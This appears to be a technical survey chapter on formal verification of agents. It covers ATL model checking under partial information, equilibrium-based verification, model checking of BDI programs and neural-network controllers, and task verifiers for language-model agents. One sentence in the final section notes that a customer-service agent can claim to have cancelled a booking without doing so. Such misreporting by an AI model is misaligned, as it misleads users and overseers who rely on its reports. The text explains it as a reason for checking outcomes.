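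Restricting the formulas makes verification somewhat easier. Coalition Logic is the part of ATL whose only temporal operator is "next", so the number of "next" operators in a formula limits how many steps ahead a program has to search. The program can therefore search the possibilities one at a time and reuse its memory. Checking a Coalition Logic formula against reactive modules is PSPACE-complete.

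### What the agents see and remember

The strategies above have perfect recall, which means that they can depend on everything that has happened. With perfect information, memory makes no difference to which ATL formulas are true, because the marking method always finds a strategy that uses only the current state. Memory does matter for ATL\*. When the model lists every transition, model checking for ATL\* is PSPACE-complete if strategies have no memory and 2EXPTIME-complete if they have perfect recall. *ATL\*AS* (2025) describes an automata-based tool for ATL\* with perfect recall. The tool also handles finite runs.

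To model limited sensors, we specify which states each agent cannot tell apart. An agent's strategy must then choose the same action in situations that look the same to it. When Bulling and colleagues limit the robots' sensors, robot 1 recognises position 1 but cannot distinguish 0 from 2, and robot 2 recognises position 2 but cannot distinguish 0 from 1. Robot 1 can then no longer be sure of avoiding position 1, because its earlier strategy was to wait at 0 and push at 2, and now it must do the same at both.

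In this version of ATL, a coalition's strategy must also succeed from every state that any member considers possible. ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩□¬*p*₁ is therefore false at position 0, because robot 2 cannot rule out that the carriage is already at position 1. It is false even though both robots could keep the carriage at position 0 by waiting. A designer who knows where the carriage starts may prefer a definition that requires success only from that position.

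The robots can bring the carriage to position 1 and keep it there without memory. Robot 2 always waits, while robot 1 pushes until it recognises position 1 and then waits too. Bulling and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they state that robots without memory cannot bring the carriage to any chosen position and keep it there. Robot 1 does need memory if robot 2 breaks down and can only wait, and robot 1 has to leave the carriage at position 2. Without memory, robot 1 either waits at position 0 and never moves the carriage, or pushes the carriage on when it reaches position 2. With memory, it can push until it sees position 1, push once more and then wait.

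The next table shows how the difficulty of checking ATL formulas depends on what the agents can see and remember. Δ₂ is like Δ₃, except that the program may use an oracle only for NP problems.

| How the model is written | Agents see everything | Partial sight, no memory | Partial sight, perfect recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of all transitions | P-complete | Δ₂-complete | undecidable |
| List of states, short rule for transitions | Δ₃-complete | Δ₃-complete | undecidable |
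| Program for each agent | EXPTIME-complete | PSPACE-complete | undecidable |

#### Partial sight without memory

In the first row, partial sight makes the problem harder because choosing an action at position 0 also fixes the action at position 2, so an algorithm can no longer work out the strategy one state at a time. *I Would If I Could* (2026), which extends ATL with changes to the actions available to agents, describes the standard method. For each coalition in the formula, starting with the innermost, the algorithm guesses a strategy that relies only on what its members can see. It then removes the transitions the strategy rules out and checks whether every remaining run satisfies the condition.

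In the last row, partial sight makes the problem easier because it leaves fewer strategies to consider. For example, with 30 agents that each control one Boolean variable and have two actions, an agent that sees all the variables needs a table with about a billion entries, so it has 2^(2³⁰) strategies even without memory. An agent that sees only its own variable needs a table with two entries and has four strategies. Together, the 30 agents then have 4³⁰, or about 10¹⁸, collective strategies, each of which fits on one page.

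Partial sight can make verification harder even within a single step. Bulling and colleagues first published a proof that model checking Coalition Logic with partial sight is P-complete when the model lists all transitions. An erratum corrects this result to P-complete for coalitions of up to two agents and NP-hard for larger ones. Each member must choose one action for all the states it cannot tell apart, and the members' actions must work together in every state that any of them considers possible.

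#### Why perfect recall makes the problem undecidable

A single agent with partial sight and perfect recall is manageable because a search can track the set of states the agent might be in, as it does for oblivious agents. With two agents, each also has to consider what the other has seen, what the other thinks it has seen, and so on without limit.

Alur and colleagues announced that ATL model checking is undecidable under imperfect information and perfect recall, based on unpublished work by Yannakakis, but Bulling and colleagues still listed this as a conjecture. Dima and Ţiplea (2011) published a proof in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*. The proof needs only three agents and the formula ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩□*ok*, which requires agents 1 and 2 to be able to avoid an error state forever.

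In the proof, the two agents simulate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Agent 3 repeatedly chooses between branches, and the others see only part of the result. After a given number of steps, many histories are possible, and each represents either a cell of the tape or the gap between two cells.

Suppose the machine's head has to move one cell to the right:

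1. In the history for the head's current cell, agent 1 can avoid the error state only by choosing an action that announces the move.
2. The history for the gap on the right looks the same to agent 1, so it has to choose the same action there.
3. In that gap, agent 2 then has to repeat the announcement to avoid the error state.
4. The history for the next cell looks the same to agent 2, so it has to repeat the announcement there too, and this puts the head in that cell.

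For a move to the left, the agents swap roles. If the machine halts, the agents have no safe action left. They can therefore avoid the error state forever exactly when the machine never halts, which no algorithm can decide in general. The game has finitely many states, but the agents must coordinate across a number of histories that grows without limit, like the tape. The strategies are easy to compute, so Dima and Ţiplea attribute the undecidability mainly to the agents' limited information.

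Model checking becomes decidable if the length of runs is bounded, because there are then only finitely many strategies to try. Restricting what each agent sees can also make it decidable. *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall* (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2018) proves this for certain classes of games, such as those with hierarchical observation, where the agents can be ranked so that each sees at least as much as the next. In Dima and Ţiplea's construction, by contrast, agents 1 and 2 each see something that the other does not.

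### When the other agents have goals

An ATL guarantee covers everything that agents outside the coalition could do, including things they would have no reason to do. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car, for which the best strategy is to stay locked in the garage if all other drivers might conspire to kill the passenger.

Rational verification instead assumes that each agent pursues its own goal. It checks which temporal properties hold if the agents' strategies form an equilibrium, usually a Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium gives each agent a strategy such that no agent can do better by changing only its own. If each agent has a goal that it either reaches or misses, only the agents that miss their goals could do better.

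Suppose the two robots can see everything again and the carriage starts at 0. Robot 1's goal is for the carriage to visit position 1, and robot 2's goal is for it to visit position 2. These are three of the equilibria:

| Robot 1's strategy | Robot 2's strategy | Where the carriage goes | Who succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always push | Always wait | 0, 1, 2, 0, … | both |
| Always wait | Push at 0, wait elsewhere | 0, 2, 2, … | only robot 2 |
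| Push at 0, wait elsewhere | Push at 0, wait elsewhere | 0, 0, 0, … | neither |

In the third equilibrium, both robots push forever and the carriage never moves. If robot 1 stops pushing, robot 2 pushes the carriage to 2 and waits there. Robot 1 can only push it back to 0, where robot 2 pushes again, so it never reaches 1. Robot 2 has the same problem if it stops pushing first.

The property "the carriage eventually moves" therefore holds in some equilibria but not all. A designer has to decide whether to require it in at least one equilibrium or in every one. If the robots' manufacturer can choose their strategies, one may be enough. If different owners program the robots separately, the property should hold in every equilibrium. Even then, the proof does not cover a robot that malfunctions or has a different goal from the one in the model.

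#### What rational verification costs

Rational verification is usually harder than checking an ATL formula. Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2019) report in *On Computational Tractability for Rational Verification* that it is 2EXPTIME-complete for LTL specifications, even if the model lists every state. Ordinary LTL model checking takes polynomial space. Finding out which equilibria exist requires knowing whether the other agents can stop each unsuccessful agent from reaching its goal, which is a synthesis problem.

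Gutierrez and colleagues show that two restrictions make rational verification much easier. One is to use GR(1), the restricted language that also works well in reactive synthesis and can express most requirements of the form "respond to every request". The other is to give the agents mean-payoff goals, where each agent tries to maximise the long-run average of a number it receives at every step. In several settings, rational verification then takes polynomial space or even polynomial time.

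*Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (2026) adds such averages to ATL itself. In the basic game of this kind, two players take turns moving on a listed graph. Deciding whether one of them can guarantee a given average is in both NP and coNP, which means that yes and no answers both have short proofs. The problem is therefore probably not complete for either class.

#### Checking an equilibrium and finding one

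*Verification and Realizability in Finite-Horizon Multiagent Systems* (Rajasekaran and Vardi, 2022) studies goals that an agent reaches after finitely many steps, such as visiting position 1. A designer names a set *W* of agents that should succeed, perhaps everyone except a known saboteur. The verification problem is whether given strategies form an equilibrium in which exactly the agents in *W* reach their goals. The realizability problem is whether any such equilibrium exists. For the two robots, such an equilibrium exists whether *W* contains both, either one alone, or neither.

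An automaton describes each agent's goal. A deterministic automaton has one possible move for each input, while a non-deterministic one may have several, only one of which has to succeed. An alternating automaton can also split into copies that must all succeed. An LTLf formula has an alternating automaton of polynomial size, but its non-deterministic automaton may be exponentially large and its deterministic one doubly exponential.

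| Type of automaton | Verification | Realizability |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Non-deterministic | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Alternating | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |

For verification, the input includes a strategy for each agent, given as a finite-state machine. The algorithm follows the single run that these strategies produce and checks that every agent in *W* reaches its goal. For each agent outside *W*, the algorithm then looks for a run on which that agent reaches its goal by acting freely while the others keep to their strategies. If such a run exists, the strategies are not the required equilibrium.

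Both steps search a graph in which each state combines the internal states of all the machines. Ten machines with ten internal states each give up to ten billion combinations, but the search has to store only the current one and a step counter. Replacing an alternating automaton with a non-deterministic one can make the graph exponentially larger in the size of the goal, but each state still fits in polynomial memory, so verification stays in PSPACE.

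For realizability, the algorithm must also determine whether the other agents can block an agent that changes its strategy. This is a game, so the algorithm must first make the automata deterministic, as in reactive synthesis. This step may make non-deterministic automata grow exponentially and alternating ones doubly exponentially. If the automata are already deterministic, deciding whether an equilibrium exists is in the same complexity class as checking a given one.

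Verification can be hard even when every agent's rule is simple and nothing is uncertain. In Rajasekaran and Vardi's proof, each of *n* agents stores the symbol in one cell of a Turing machine's tape. Each agent's strategy depends only on its own symbol and those of its neighbours, and together the agents carry out the machine's computation. All the agents reach their goals exactly when the machine accepts. The system has only one run, but it may be exponentially long.

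Most of this research assumes that the system and the strategies are deterministic. *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems* (2025) adds probabilities. It also considers subgame-perfect equilibria, in which no agent could do better by changing its strategy after any history, including histories that the equilibrium would never produce. This rules out equilibria that depend on threats an agent would have no reason to carry out, but the equilibrium in which both robots push forever remains. If robot 1 gives way, the carriage goes to position 2, and robot 2 has then reached its goal and loses nothing by continuing to block robot 1.

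## How are agents with beliefs, or with neural networks inside, made checkable?

The definitions so far treat an agent as a function from runs to actions and do not specify how it chooses each action. Many engineers build this function out of beliefs and goals, and others train a neural network to compute it. To verify either kind of agent, one has to connect its internals to states and runs that a verifier can examine.

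### The grounding problem

Suppose the delivery van's owner wants a guarantee that the van turns off at the fork only when it believes it is carrying a southern crate. A run records where the van was and what it did. To check the guarantee, a verifier also needs a rule that determines what the van believes at each moment.

Logics of belief usually define this rule using possible worlds. A world is one complete way things could be, and the model links each world to the worlds the agent considers possible in it. The agent believes *p* in a world if *p* is true in every world linked to it. For instance, if the van considers both a northern and a southern crate possible, it believes that it has a crate but has no belief about where the crate should go.

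The van's program, however, consists of instructions, variables and sensor readings, not a list of possible worlds. Two logicians could draw different links, so that the van believes its crate is southern under one set but not the other, and nothing in the program would show which set was right. This is the grounding problem. Unless the program's states determine the links, there is nothing to check the program against.

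### Knowledge as what an agent can tell apart

Interpreted systems, which Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi described in a 1995 book, derive the links from the program. A global state *g* consists of the environment's state and a local state *l*ᵢ for each agent *i*, which contains everything in that agent's memory and sensors. An agent cannot tell two global states apart if its local state is the same in both. It knows *p* if *p* holds in every reachable global state that it cannot tell from the present one:

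$$g\models K_i\,p\iff g'\models p\ \text{ for every reachable } g' \text{ with } l'_i=l_i$$

Suppose the van is at the fork with a northern crate, and its sensors show only its location. Whether it knows that the crate is northern depends on its memory and on the dispatcher:

| What the van remembers | What the dispatcher may do | Does the van know its crate is northern? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Use either bay | no |
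| Nothing | Use only the northern bay | yes |
| Which bay it used | Use either bay | yes |

The van runs the same program in the first two rows. It gains knowledge in the second row only because there is no reachable state where it is at the fork with a southern crate. A verifier therefore needs both the program and the environment to determine what an agent knows.

An agent's knowledge is easy to check if the model's states are listed. An algorithm groups the reachable global states by the agent's local state, and the agent knows *p* throughout a group exactly when *p* holds in every state in it. CTLK, the logic in Lomuscio and Raimondi's study of concurrent programs, adds this kind of knowledge to branching-time logic.

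The definition has two awkward consequences. First, an agent can never know something false, because the present state is always one of the states it cannot rule out. The definition therefore cannot describe a van that mistakes a southern crate for a northern one. Second, an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows. If its memory contains a 400-digit number, it knows the number's prime factors, even if it could never compute them, because they are the same in every state with that number in memory.

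### Beliefs as entries in a program

In the belief-desire-intention (BDI) approach, programmers give an agent explicit beliefs, which may be false, along with goals and a library of plans. Each plan has a trigger, a condition on the agent's beliefs and goals, and a list of things to do. For example, a rescue robot might have a plan that applies when its goal is to leave the area and it believes that its current square has no survivor and that another square is unchecked. Under this plan, the robot records the current square as empty and moves to the unchecked one. In each reasoning cycle, the agent takes in percepts, selects an intention, looks for a plan that applies and carries out part of it.

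Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2011), in *Model checking agent programming languages*, built a model checker for such programs. Its property language is LTL with extra operators that refer directly to the program's data:

- The agent believes *f* if the language's own inference procedure derives *f* from the stored beliefs.
- It has the goal *f* if *f* is in its set of goals.
- It intends *f* if *f* is one of its goals and it has selected a plan for achieving it.

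Two further operators refer to the agent's last action and to what is true in the simulated environment. These definitions solve the grounding problem by letting the checker look up an agent's beliefs. The agent believes only what its own rules derive, so storing a large number does not give it beliefs about the number's factors. These definitions also prevent the language from expressing one agent's beliefs about another agent's beliefs.

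The checker runs the agent's actual program in an interpreter written in Java. The interpreter in turn runs on Java PathFinder, a special virtual machine that can save the state of a program and return to it later:

1. Whenever the program could continue in more than one way, the machine saves the state and follows one of them.
2. After each reasoning cycle, the checker updates a Büchi automaton that looks for violations of the property.
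3. If the combination of program state and automaton state has occurred before, the machine goes back to the last saved state and tries another continuation.
4. If the automaton accepts a run, the checker reports that run as a counterexample.

Step 3 works only if the machine treats equivalent states as identical. A counter of elapsed cycles would make every state differ from the earlier ones, so the programmer has to exclude it from the comparison.

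Checking agents by running the real program is slow. Dennis and colleagues tested two robots that collect and burn rubbish on a grid of 25 squares. Checking one property took 9 hours for 23,655 states. Earlier researchers had translated the same agents into the input language of Spin, an established model checker, which examined 333,413 states in 65 seconds. The new checker spent about 1.4 seconds on each state, roughly 7,000 times as long as Spin. But a translation for Spin covers only one agent language, and an error in it could make the result wrong for the real program.

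### Satellites that have to keep formation

*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) applied the checker to satellites in low Earth orbit. Such a satellite is in view of a ground station for only 5 to 15 minutes at a time, so it has to deal with many faults by itself. Each satellite had thrusters in three directions (*x*, *y* and *z*), and each thruster had two fuel lines, so the agent could switch to the other line if one broke.

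The agent never handled raw sensor readings. A separate program, the abstraction engine, turned fuel pressures and coordinates into beliefs such as "thruster *x* is broken" or "close to the middle position". For verification, the researchers replaced the engine and everything behind it with an environment that supplied these beliefs at random each time the agent acted. The model checker then tried every combination the researchers had allowed.

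| Situation | What the agent eventually believes | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No thruster fails | It is keeping its position | 33 | 10 s |
| Thruster *x* may fail, but switching lines always repairs it | It is keeping its position | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| Any thruster may fail | It is keeping its position, or a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| A leader directs four satellites into a line | The satellites have formed a line | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |

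These guarantees depend on stated assumptions. In the first row, the researchers assume that the agent receives a plan after requesting one, and that after carrying out the plan it comes to believe that it is in position. Given these assumptions, they mainly have to prove that the agent requests a plan, carries it out and then maintains its position. The researchers also wanted to prove the second row's result for failures in all three thrusters, but the property's automaton became too large to build in a reasonable time.

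The model checker found errors in software that had already been through tests in simulation and on a hardware test rig. The plans did not cover some cases, such as a thruster that fails again after a repair, or a new failure report that arrives after the agent has abandoned its manoeuvre. The researchers added plans for these cases.

Every property in the table concerns what the agent believes. Dennis and colleagues argue that beliefs are the right thing to verify, because no model can establish what will happen in orbit, but a proof can establish that the agent never deliberately chooses something it believes to be unsafe. They read their safety formula, □*B*¬*bad*, as "the agent never believes that something bad happens", but that reading fits □¬*B* *bad* instead. An agent with no beliefs satisfies □¬*B* *bad* but fails □*B*¬*bad*, which requires it always to believe that nothing bad is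 happening.

Proving that an agent's beliefs match the facts takes further assumptions. The researchers proved by model checking that the rescue robot either comes to believe it has seen a survivor or comes to believe it has visited every square. They then assumed that its sensors and motors work and that the survivor stays still, and deduced that the robot actually finds the survivor. Without the last assumption the deduction fails, because a moving survivor might always be in a different square from the robot.

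### Agents whose rule is a neural network

A trained neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies a simple function to the total *z*. The most convenient function for verification is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns max(0, *z*). Training sets the weights, but nobody writes down what any of them means, and the network contains no entries for beliefs or plans.

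Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues (2018), in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, defined agents and environments of this kind with states and actions that are lists of real numbers. In the extended version of Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, a neural agent-environment system consists of a set *S* of states, a set *Act* of actions, and

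$$act:\ S\to Act,\qquad t_E:\ S\times Act\to\wp(S),\qquad I\subseteq S$$

The network computes *act*, so the agent is reactive. The function *t*_E replaces τ, and the environment is history-independent. The system may start in any state in the set *I*, which can be infinite. Both *act* and *t*_E must be piecewise linear, which means they are made up of finitely many linear pieces. *t*_E may also return only a limited number of next states.

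For example, a single neuron can control a heater. If the temperature is *T*, the neuron sets the heating to *a* = max(0, 20 − *T*). In the next hour, the heating raises the temperature by *a*/2, and an open window lowers it by 3 degrees. The room starts between 15 and 22 degrees, and the temperature must never fall to 14. A graph search cannot list all the states, because there are infinitely many temperatures between 15 and 22.

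### Why the check needs a bound

In a history-independent environment with a finite list of states, a graph search can decide whether a reactive agent ever reaches a goal. If the states are described by real numbers, the same question is undecidable, even if the environment is deterministic and starts in a known state. *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2021) proves this by storing the tape of a Turing machine in the digits of two numbers.

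The machine uses only the symbols 0, 1 and 2. A state of the environment contains the machine's internal state, the symbol under its head, and two numbers that encode the tape to the left and right of the head. Suppose the left side is 0.1, the symbol is 1 and the right side is 0.12. If the machine writes 2 and moves right, the left side becomes (2 + 0.1)/10 = 0.21. Multiplying the right side by ten gives 1.2, so the new symbol is 1 and the new right side is 0.2. The system reaches its goal exactly when the machine halts.

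A piecewise linear function made of ReLUs can read off a digit because the limit on symbols leaves gaps between the possible inputs. After multiplication by ten, the number is always between 0 and 0.23, between 1 and 1.23, or between 2 and 2.23. The function is continuous, so it can't jump from one digit to the next as rounding down does, but it can rise inside the gaps, where no input falls.

The proof needs numbers with unlimited precision. A real computer with 64-bit numbers would lose the far end of the tape after about sixteen digits, and it has finitely many states. But four such numbers have 2²⁵⁶ combinations, so a graph search is still impractical.

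The problem becomes decidable if the property concerns a fixed number of steps. Akintunde and colleagues use a bounded form of the branching-time logic CTL, in which AXᵏφ means that φ holds after *k* steps on every path, and EXᵏφ means that it does on at least one. The basic statements φ are linear inequalities, such as *T* > 14. Over *k* steps, the network and the environment together have finitely many linear pieces, so an algorithm can examine them one by one even though there are infinitely many starting states.

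Akintunde and colleagues show that verification for this logic is in coNEXPTIME, which is like coNP but allows counterexamples of exponential length. Counterexamples can be this long because refuting a claim that some path succeeds may require showing that every path fails, and with three outcomes at each of ten steps there are 59,049 paths. The problem is also PSPACE-hard. In the proof, the environment sets the variables of a quantified formula one at a time, the property uses AX for each "for all" and EX for each "there is", and the network evaluates the formula at the end. These two results do not determine the problem's exact complexity.

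Verifying bounded safety, which requires every state on every path of up to *k* steps to be safe, is coNP-complete, as it was for maintenance tasks with short runs. Here it is coNP-hard even for a single step. Running a network on one input is quick, but checking whether any of infinitely many inputs leads to a bad output can be as hard as deciding whether a logical formula can be satisfied.

### Turning the network into inequalities

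The verifier encodes whether the system can fail as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a set of linear inequalities in which some variables can be any real number and others must be integers. A standard solver then searches for values that satisfy every inequality, and any such values describe a failing run. Bounded model checking uses a SAT solver in the same way.

The only part of the network that is not already linear is max(0, *z*). Suppose *z* is known to lie between a lower bound *l* < 0 and an upper bound *u* > 0. A variable δ that must be 0 or 1 then acts as a switch:

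$$x\ge 0,\qquad x\ge z,\qquad x\le u\,\delta,\qquad x\le z-l\,(1-\delta)$$

If δ = 1, these force *x* = *z*. If δ = 0, they force *x* = 0. In both cases *x* is max(0, *z*).

For the heater, *z* = 20 − *T* is between −2 and 5. A second switch ω is 1 if the window is open. The question of whether the temperature can fall to 14 within an hour becomes

$$\begin{aligned}&15\le T\le 22,\quad a\ge 0,\quad a\ge 20-T,\quad a\le 5\delta,\quad a\le 20-T+2(1-\delta),\\ &T'=T+\tfrac{a}{2}-3\omega,\quad T'\le 14\end{aligned}$$

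With δ = 1, the heating is 20 − *T*, so *T*′ is at least 14.5. With δ = 0, the heating is off and *T* is at least 20, so *T*′ is at least 17. No values satisfy all the conditions, which proves safety for every starting temperature at once.

Checking *k* steps takes *k* copies of the inequalities, with the final state of each copy used as the starting state of the next. A network with 100 neurons therefore needs up to 1,000 switches for ten steps. Tight bounds *l* and *u* greatly reduce the search. If they show that *z* is always positive, the verifier can fix δ at 1 in advance, and it can often use the bounds to rule out whole branches.

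Two methods have been tried for handling the environment's choices. The monolithic method puts all the possible outcomes into one large program. The compositional method uses a separate, smaller program for each series of outcomes, so several processors can work on them at once and all can stop when one finds a failure.

### Slippery ice and descending aircraft

Akintunde and colleagues tested both methods on an ordinary desktop computer. These are some of the results, with a limit of one hour for each check:

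| System | Neurons in hidden layers | Steps | Monolithic | Compositional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake: never enters a hole | 64 | 8 | 58 min | 10 s |
| Frozen lake: never enters a hole | 64 | 10 | no answer | 111 s |
| Frozen lake: avoids the holes and is at the goal on the last step | 64 | 10 | 31 s, fails | 0.4 s, fails |
| Aircraft descending at 19.5 ft/s | 900 | 10 | 0.5 s | 170 s |
| Aircraft descending at 40 ft/s | 900 | 10 | 29 min | 36 min |
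| Aircraft descending at 43.5 ft/s | 900 | 10 | no answer | no answer |

The frozen lake is a grid of nine squares, numbered row by row, with holes at squares 3 and 7. The agent starts at square 1 and has to reach square 9. Because the ice is slippery, the agent may move in the direction it chooses or to either side of that direction. The trained network always avoided the holes but was not guaranteed to reach the goal.

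No agent could do so, because square 1 is in a corner, and whichever direction the agent chooses there, at least one of the three possible moves is into a wall and leaves it where it is. The failure is therefore due to the ice rather than the network. The safety result can also be obtained with less computation. The network has only nine possible inputs, so one can run it on each of them, draw at most 27 arrows and apply ordinary graph search. This takes a moment and covers runs of any length, whereas the monolithic method needed almost an hour for eight steps. The frozen lake is therefore useful for testing the software, but gives no reason to choose it over simpler methods.

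The aircraft example needs the new method because altitude and climb rate are real numbers. VerticalCAS is an experimental collision-avoidance system that gives a pilot advice every second, such as "do not descend" or "climb". It has nine neural networks, one for each possible previous piece of advice, each with five hidden layers of 20 neurons. The pilot is part of the environment and may respond with any of three accelerations. At the start, another aircraft is between 129 and 133 feet below, and the two will be close horizontally in 25 seconds. The property to check is that the aircraft are still more than 100 feet apart vertically after *k* seconds.

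If the aircraft is descending at 19.5 feet per second, it stays outside the 100-foot zone. At 22.5 feet per second the verifier found a failure after three seconds, and one can confirm it by hand. The system advises the pilot to climb each time, and the pilot responds with the weakest permitted acceleration, 8.05 feet per second squared. In three seconds the aircraft sinks by

$$22.5\times 3-\tfrac12\times 8.05\times 3^2=31.275\ \text{feet}$$

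so an aircraft that was 129 feet below is now only 97.725 feet below.

The running times depend heavily on the encoding. In the 2020 version by Akintunde and colleagues, the monolithic program for four steps at a descent of 19.5 feet per second had 14,542 constraints and 11,969 variables, and the solver gave no answer in two hours. A year later the same check took 0.14 seconds. The later program computes much tighter bounds and leaves out whichever of the nine networks cannot be in use at a given step. A newer solver version may also have helped. The slowest cases are now the descents near the border between safe and unsafe, where the bounds are too loose to settle the question early.

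### Runs of any length and networks with memory

Raising the bound step by step never proves that the heater is safe forever. If the window stays open and the room starts at 15 degrees, the temperature falls to 14.5, 14.25, 14.125 and so on, getting closer to 14 each hour without reaching it. Akintunde and colleagues proposed in 2018 to compute all the states reachable in one step, two steps and so on until the set stops growing, but here the set grows forever. The solver in these experiments also accepts a condition that is wrong by up to a millionth. After twenty hours the temperature is less than a millionth of a degree above 14, so the solver may report a failure that cannot happen.

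An invariant, a condition that every step preserves, avoids this problem, as it did for the heater and the valve. If *T* is above 14, the next temperature is also above 14, even with the window open, so a room that starts above 14 never cools to 14. *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2023) applies this idea to agents with recurrent neural networks, which pass a list of numbers from each step to the next as a memory. Its algorithm for unbounded runs is sound, meaning that its positive answers are correct. Because the general problem is undecidable, no sound algorithm can settle every case.

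*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) extends this to any LTL property and to several agents with memory. The paper tests its method on standard reinforcement learning environments and reports that it checks bounded properties about ten times as fast as earlier methods. As of 2026, few verifiers can also account for the probability of each next state.

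### The embedding gap

A verifier for neural networks accepts only conditions on numbers, such as inequalities between a network's inputs and outputs, but engineers want to prove properties of the problem, such as that aircraft will not collide. The difference between the two is called the embedding gap. Proving the numerical condition establishes the property of the problem only if the translation between them is correct, which the verifier cannot check.

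Units and scaling are one source of mistakes. Engineers often scale a network's inputs before training, so altitudes from −3,000 to 3,000 feet might become numbers from −1 to 1. Suppose an engineer forgets this and asks the verifier to prove that the network does not advise climbing whenever the other aircraft is more than 100 feet above. No scaled input exceeds 1, so the condition "more than 100" is never met, and the verifier correctly proves a statement that has no bearing on any flight. One remedy is to write the property in feet and have a program do the scaling for both the network and the verifier.

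Published work contains slips in units and starting values. Akintunde and colleagues list advice such as "climb at least 1500 ft/s", which is faster than sound, so the unit must be feet per minute. In their pendulum experiment, the stated starting angles are between about −0.39 and −0.20 radians, but the failing run they report starts at −0.049. These may only be errors in the text, but a reader cannot tell from it what the verifier checked.

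Even a correct formula may not express the real concern. A near mid-air collision means coming within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally, but the aircraft property covers only the vertical distance. In the failing run above, the aircraft are still 22 seconds from being close horizontally, so the formula fails even though no collision is near. Checking the dangerous moment would take 25 steps, with 3²⁵, or about 850 billion, possible sequences of accelerations.

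The formula can also miss a violation because it is evaluated only at whole seconds. If the aircraft were descending at 21.7 feet per second and everything else stayed the same, the other aircraft would be 101.7 feet below after two seconds and 100.1 feet below after three. In between, the distance would drop to about 99.75 feet, which the check would miss.

The translation is far harder when a network's inputs are the pixels of a camera image, because no list of linear inequalities defines the images that contain a pedestrian. Researchers therefore often prove instead that small changes to the pixels of one photograph do not change the network's answer. Akintunde and colleagues point out that this is a special case of the reachability question. But a small change to the scene can cause large changes to the pixels. If a pedestrian's shirt has vertical black and white stripes one pixel wide,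 moving one pixel sideways turns every black pixel of the shirt white and every white pixel black.

One can use the neural network only for perception and write the rest of the agent by hand. *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Akintunde, Botoeva et al.) defines such agents and checks them against a bounded form of ATL. If a car's hand-written code brakes whenever the network's output is "pedestrian", that is straightforward to prove, but proving that the car brakes for actual pedestrians would still require a definition, in terms of pixels, of when the network's output is correct.

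## How are the three terms defined for agents built on language models?

An agent built on a language model works with ordinary text. For example, when a customer writes "cancel my booking and refund me", the model replies with a tool call, a request for a program to do something such as look up the booking. The software around the model, called the harness, carries out the call and adds the result to the conversation. The model then writes its next call.

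The classical definition of an agent fits agents built on language models fairly well. The conversation so far is the run, the tool calls are the actions, and the model is a function from runs to actions. The model usually chooses its words partly at random, but a modeller can treat this randomness as part of the environment, as with an agent that tosses coins.

The definitions of environment and task fit language-model agents less well. The environment consists of computers, databases and people, and nobody has written down its state transformer function, whereas the neural collision-avoidance system came with equations for how the aircraft move. An engineer can take an action and observe one next state, but cannot list the others that might have followed. The task is given as a sentence, which does not specify for every run whether it succeeds or fails.

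### Turning the sentence into a program

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, present a system that has a coding agent turn the sentence into a program. They call this program a verifier. It judges one attempt at the task and returns "pass", "fail" or no verdict. Their definitions correspond to the classical ones as follows:

| Classical term | Counterpart in Veritas |
|---|---|
| Initial state *e*₀ | The files and data before the attempt |
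| Run | The trajectory, which lists the agent's messages and tool calls |
| Last state of the run | The files and data after the attempt |
| Task specification Ψ | The task statement in words, and the verifier written from it |
| Agent | Whatever produced the attempt |
| State transformer function τ | None, because a real computer executes the attempt |

The task specification for agents built on language models is split into a task statement and a verifier. The verifier can be wrong about what counts as success, because it may not match the task statement. This error cannot arise in the classical theory, where the single specification Ψ defines success.

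A verifier may also have access to less than the whole run. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, it checks only the code after the attempt. It can therefore check an achievement task such as "the bug is gone", but not whether the agent avoided opening a private file, unless opening the file leaves a trace. In τ²-bench, where agents serve the customers of an airline or a bank, the verifier has the messages and the contents of the database before and after the run. If these disagree, the verdict follows the database, because an agent can write that it has cancelled a booking without doing so. Goodwin wanted an outward sign of success for much the same reason.

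The coding agent writes the verifier before any attempt exists and without seeing a correct solution. This keeps the classical order, in which the task comes before the agent, but it leaves the coding agent with nothing to test its verifier on. Veritas instead gives the coding agent a list of the evidence that the verifier will receive, a library of 19,603 rules that task statements tend to leave out, and nine principles, one of which is that an attempt that does nothing must fail.

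To test the system, Zhang and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of the benchmarks' own verifiers, after removing tasks and attempts on which they had found the official verdict unreliable. They measured agreement with Cohen's κ:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of attempts on which the two verdicts agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A missing verdict counts as an error. The next table compares Veritas with seven ordinary harnesses, all using the language model GLM-5.2:

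| Benchmark | Tasks | Veritas | Best ordinary harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 58 | 0.787 | 0.726 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 138 | 0.720 | 0.693 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 33 | 0.465 | 0.387 |
| TB-Science (scientific computing) | 39 | 0.548 | 0.474 |

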